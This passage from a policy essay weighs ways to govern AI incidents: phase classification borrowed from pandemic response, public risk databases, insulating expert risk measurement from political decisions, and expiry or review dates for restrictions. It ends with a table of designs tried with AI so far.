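Health agencies had to act during the Covid-19 pandemic before they had reliable counts, so they classified outbreaks by phase. Abraham and colleagues propose that expert panels do the same for each type of AI incident. Their six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion without effective controls, endemic (continuing at a steady level) and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Officials might only monitor a harm in the first two phases, but would send investigators at once if it was expanding rapidly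 or was endemic and unmitigated.

This would help with chronic harms, because a panel could keep a problem on the agenda without waiting for a new incident. Panels would also have to consider exposure and reporting, which a headline count omits.

But the classification depends heavily on judgement. For deepfakes since March 2022, the researchers' formula gave "endemic and mitigated". They changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure was working. The change was reasonable, but companies and campaigners would lobby a panel over this kind of choice. The written criteria also overlap, since a rare but growing harm meets those for both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The researchers suggest that fewer phases might work better.

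### Insulated officials and a public database

Kuran and Sunstein proposed two reforms to protect policy from availability cascades. One would better insulate civil servants from public demands for new rules. The other would create a scientific database that anyone could easily consult, so that people would depend less on popular beliefs about risk.

A database would be cheap and would help journalists put an incident in proportion, but it would probably not stop a scare by itself. Apple sales fell despite the EPA's much lower estimate of the risk from Alar. For many AI harms, an accurate entry would also have to list the rate as unknown.

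Insulating officials from public pressure is riskier. It might have helped them resist demands for panic measures over Alar, but the Dutch and Australian benefits officials were already well insulated from the people they harmed, and journalists, lawyers and members of parliament had to stop them. The economists Viscusi and Gayer give examples of government policies that also reflect behavioural and political biases. Kahan and colleagues object that handing decisions to insulated experts overrides the public's values.

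The best response is to insulate the measurement of risk from politics, but not the decision about how to act on it. Experts could estimate how likely a system is to be dangerous, much as the NTSB determines the causes of accidents without writing regulations. Elected officials would then decide how to weigh a missed danger against a lost benefit. Experts can still neglect a problem by choosing not to measure it, so the public needs a way to demand that they measure it.

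### Rules that expire

An expiry clause helps keep emergency measures from outlasting the emergency. Samsung called its 2023 ban on chatbots temporary, but its device division barred outside chatbots for three years. A fixed end date would have forced managers to justify each extension.

Legislatures have often treated expiry dates as a formality. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A useful rule can also lapse through neglect, as American security standards for factories and stores holding dangerous chemicals did in July 2023 when Congress did not renew them.

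A review date, which leaves a rule in force unless somebody repeals it, is safer for rules that do little harm if they continue by mistake, such as a duty to report incidents. An expiry date is better for a ban or suspension, which does more harm if it continues by mistake. A third method, used in California's freeway ban on Waymo, is to end the restriction when the company corrects the fault. This ties the restriction to the danger, provided the regulator specifies what counts as a correction.

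### What anyone has tried with AI

Most of these designs have a long record in other fields but hardly any in AI. The closest thing to a confidential exchange among labs is an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the labs were using the agreement.

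| Design | Use with AI so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure data | California collects mileage from companies testing self-driving cars | Researchers can calculate crash rates |
| Near-miss reports | US guidance has recommended them since October 2026 | Too early to judge |
| Blame-free investigation | The NTSB investigates self-driving car crashes | It found causes beyond the operator's distraction in Tempe |
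| Triggers set in advance | OpenAI's staff must pause after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false | Too early to judge |
| Control limits and phases | Abraham and colleagues applied them to past incidents | News-based phases barely matched those from official crash reports |
| ASRS-style immunity, a public risk database | Proposals only | None |

From January 2027, New York's law will usually require the largest labs to report the same incidents much sooner than California's does. If both states record when labs discovered and reported each incident, researchers could compare the two states to see whether the shorter deadline brings earlier warnings or only less complete reports.
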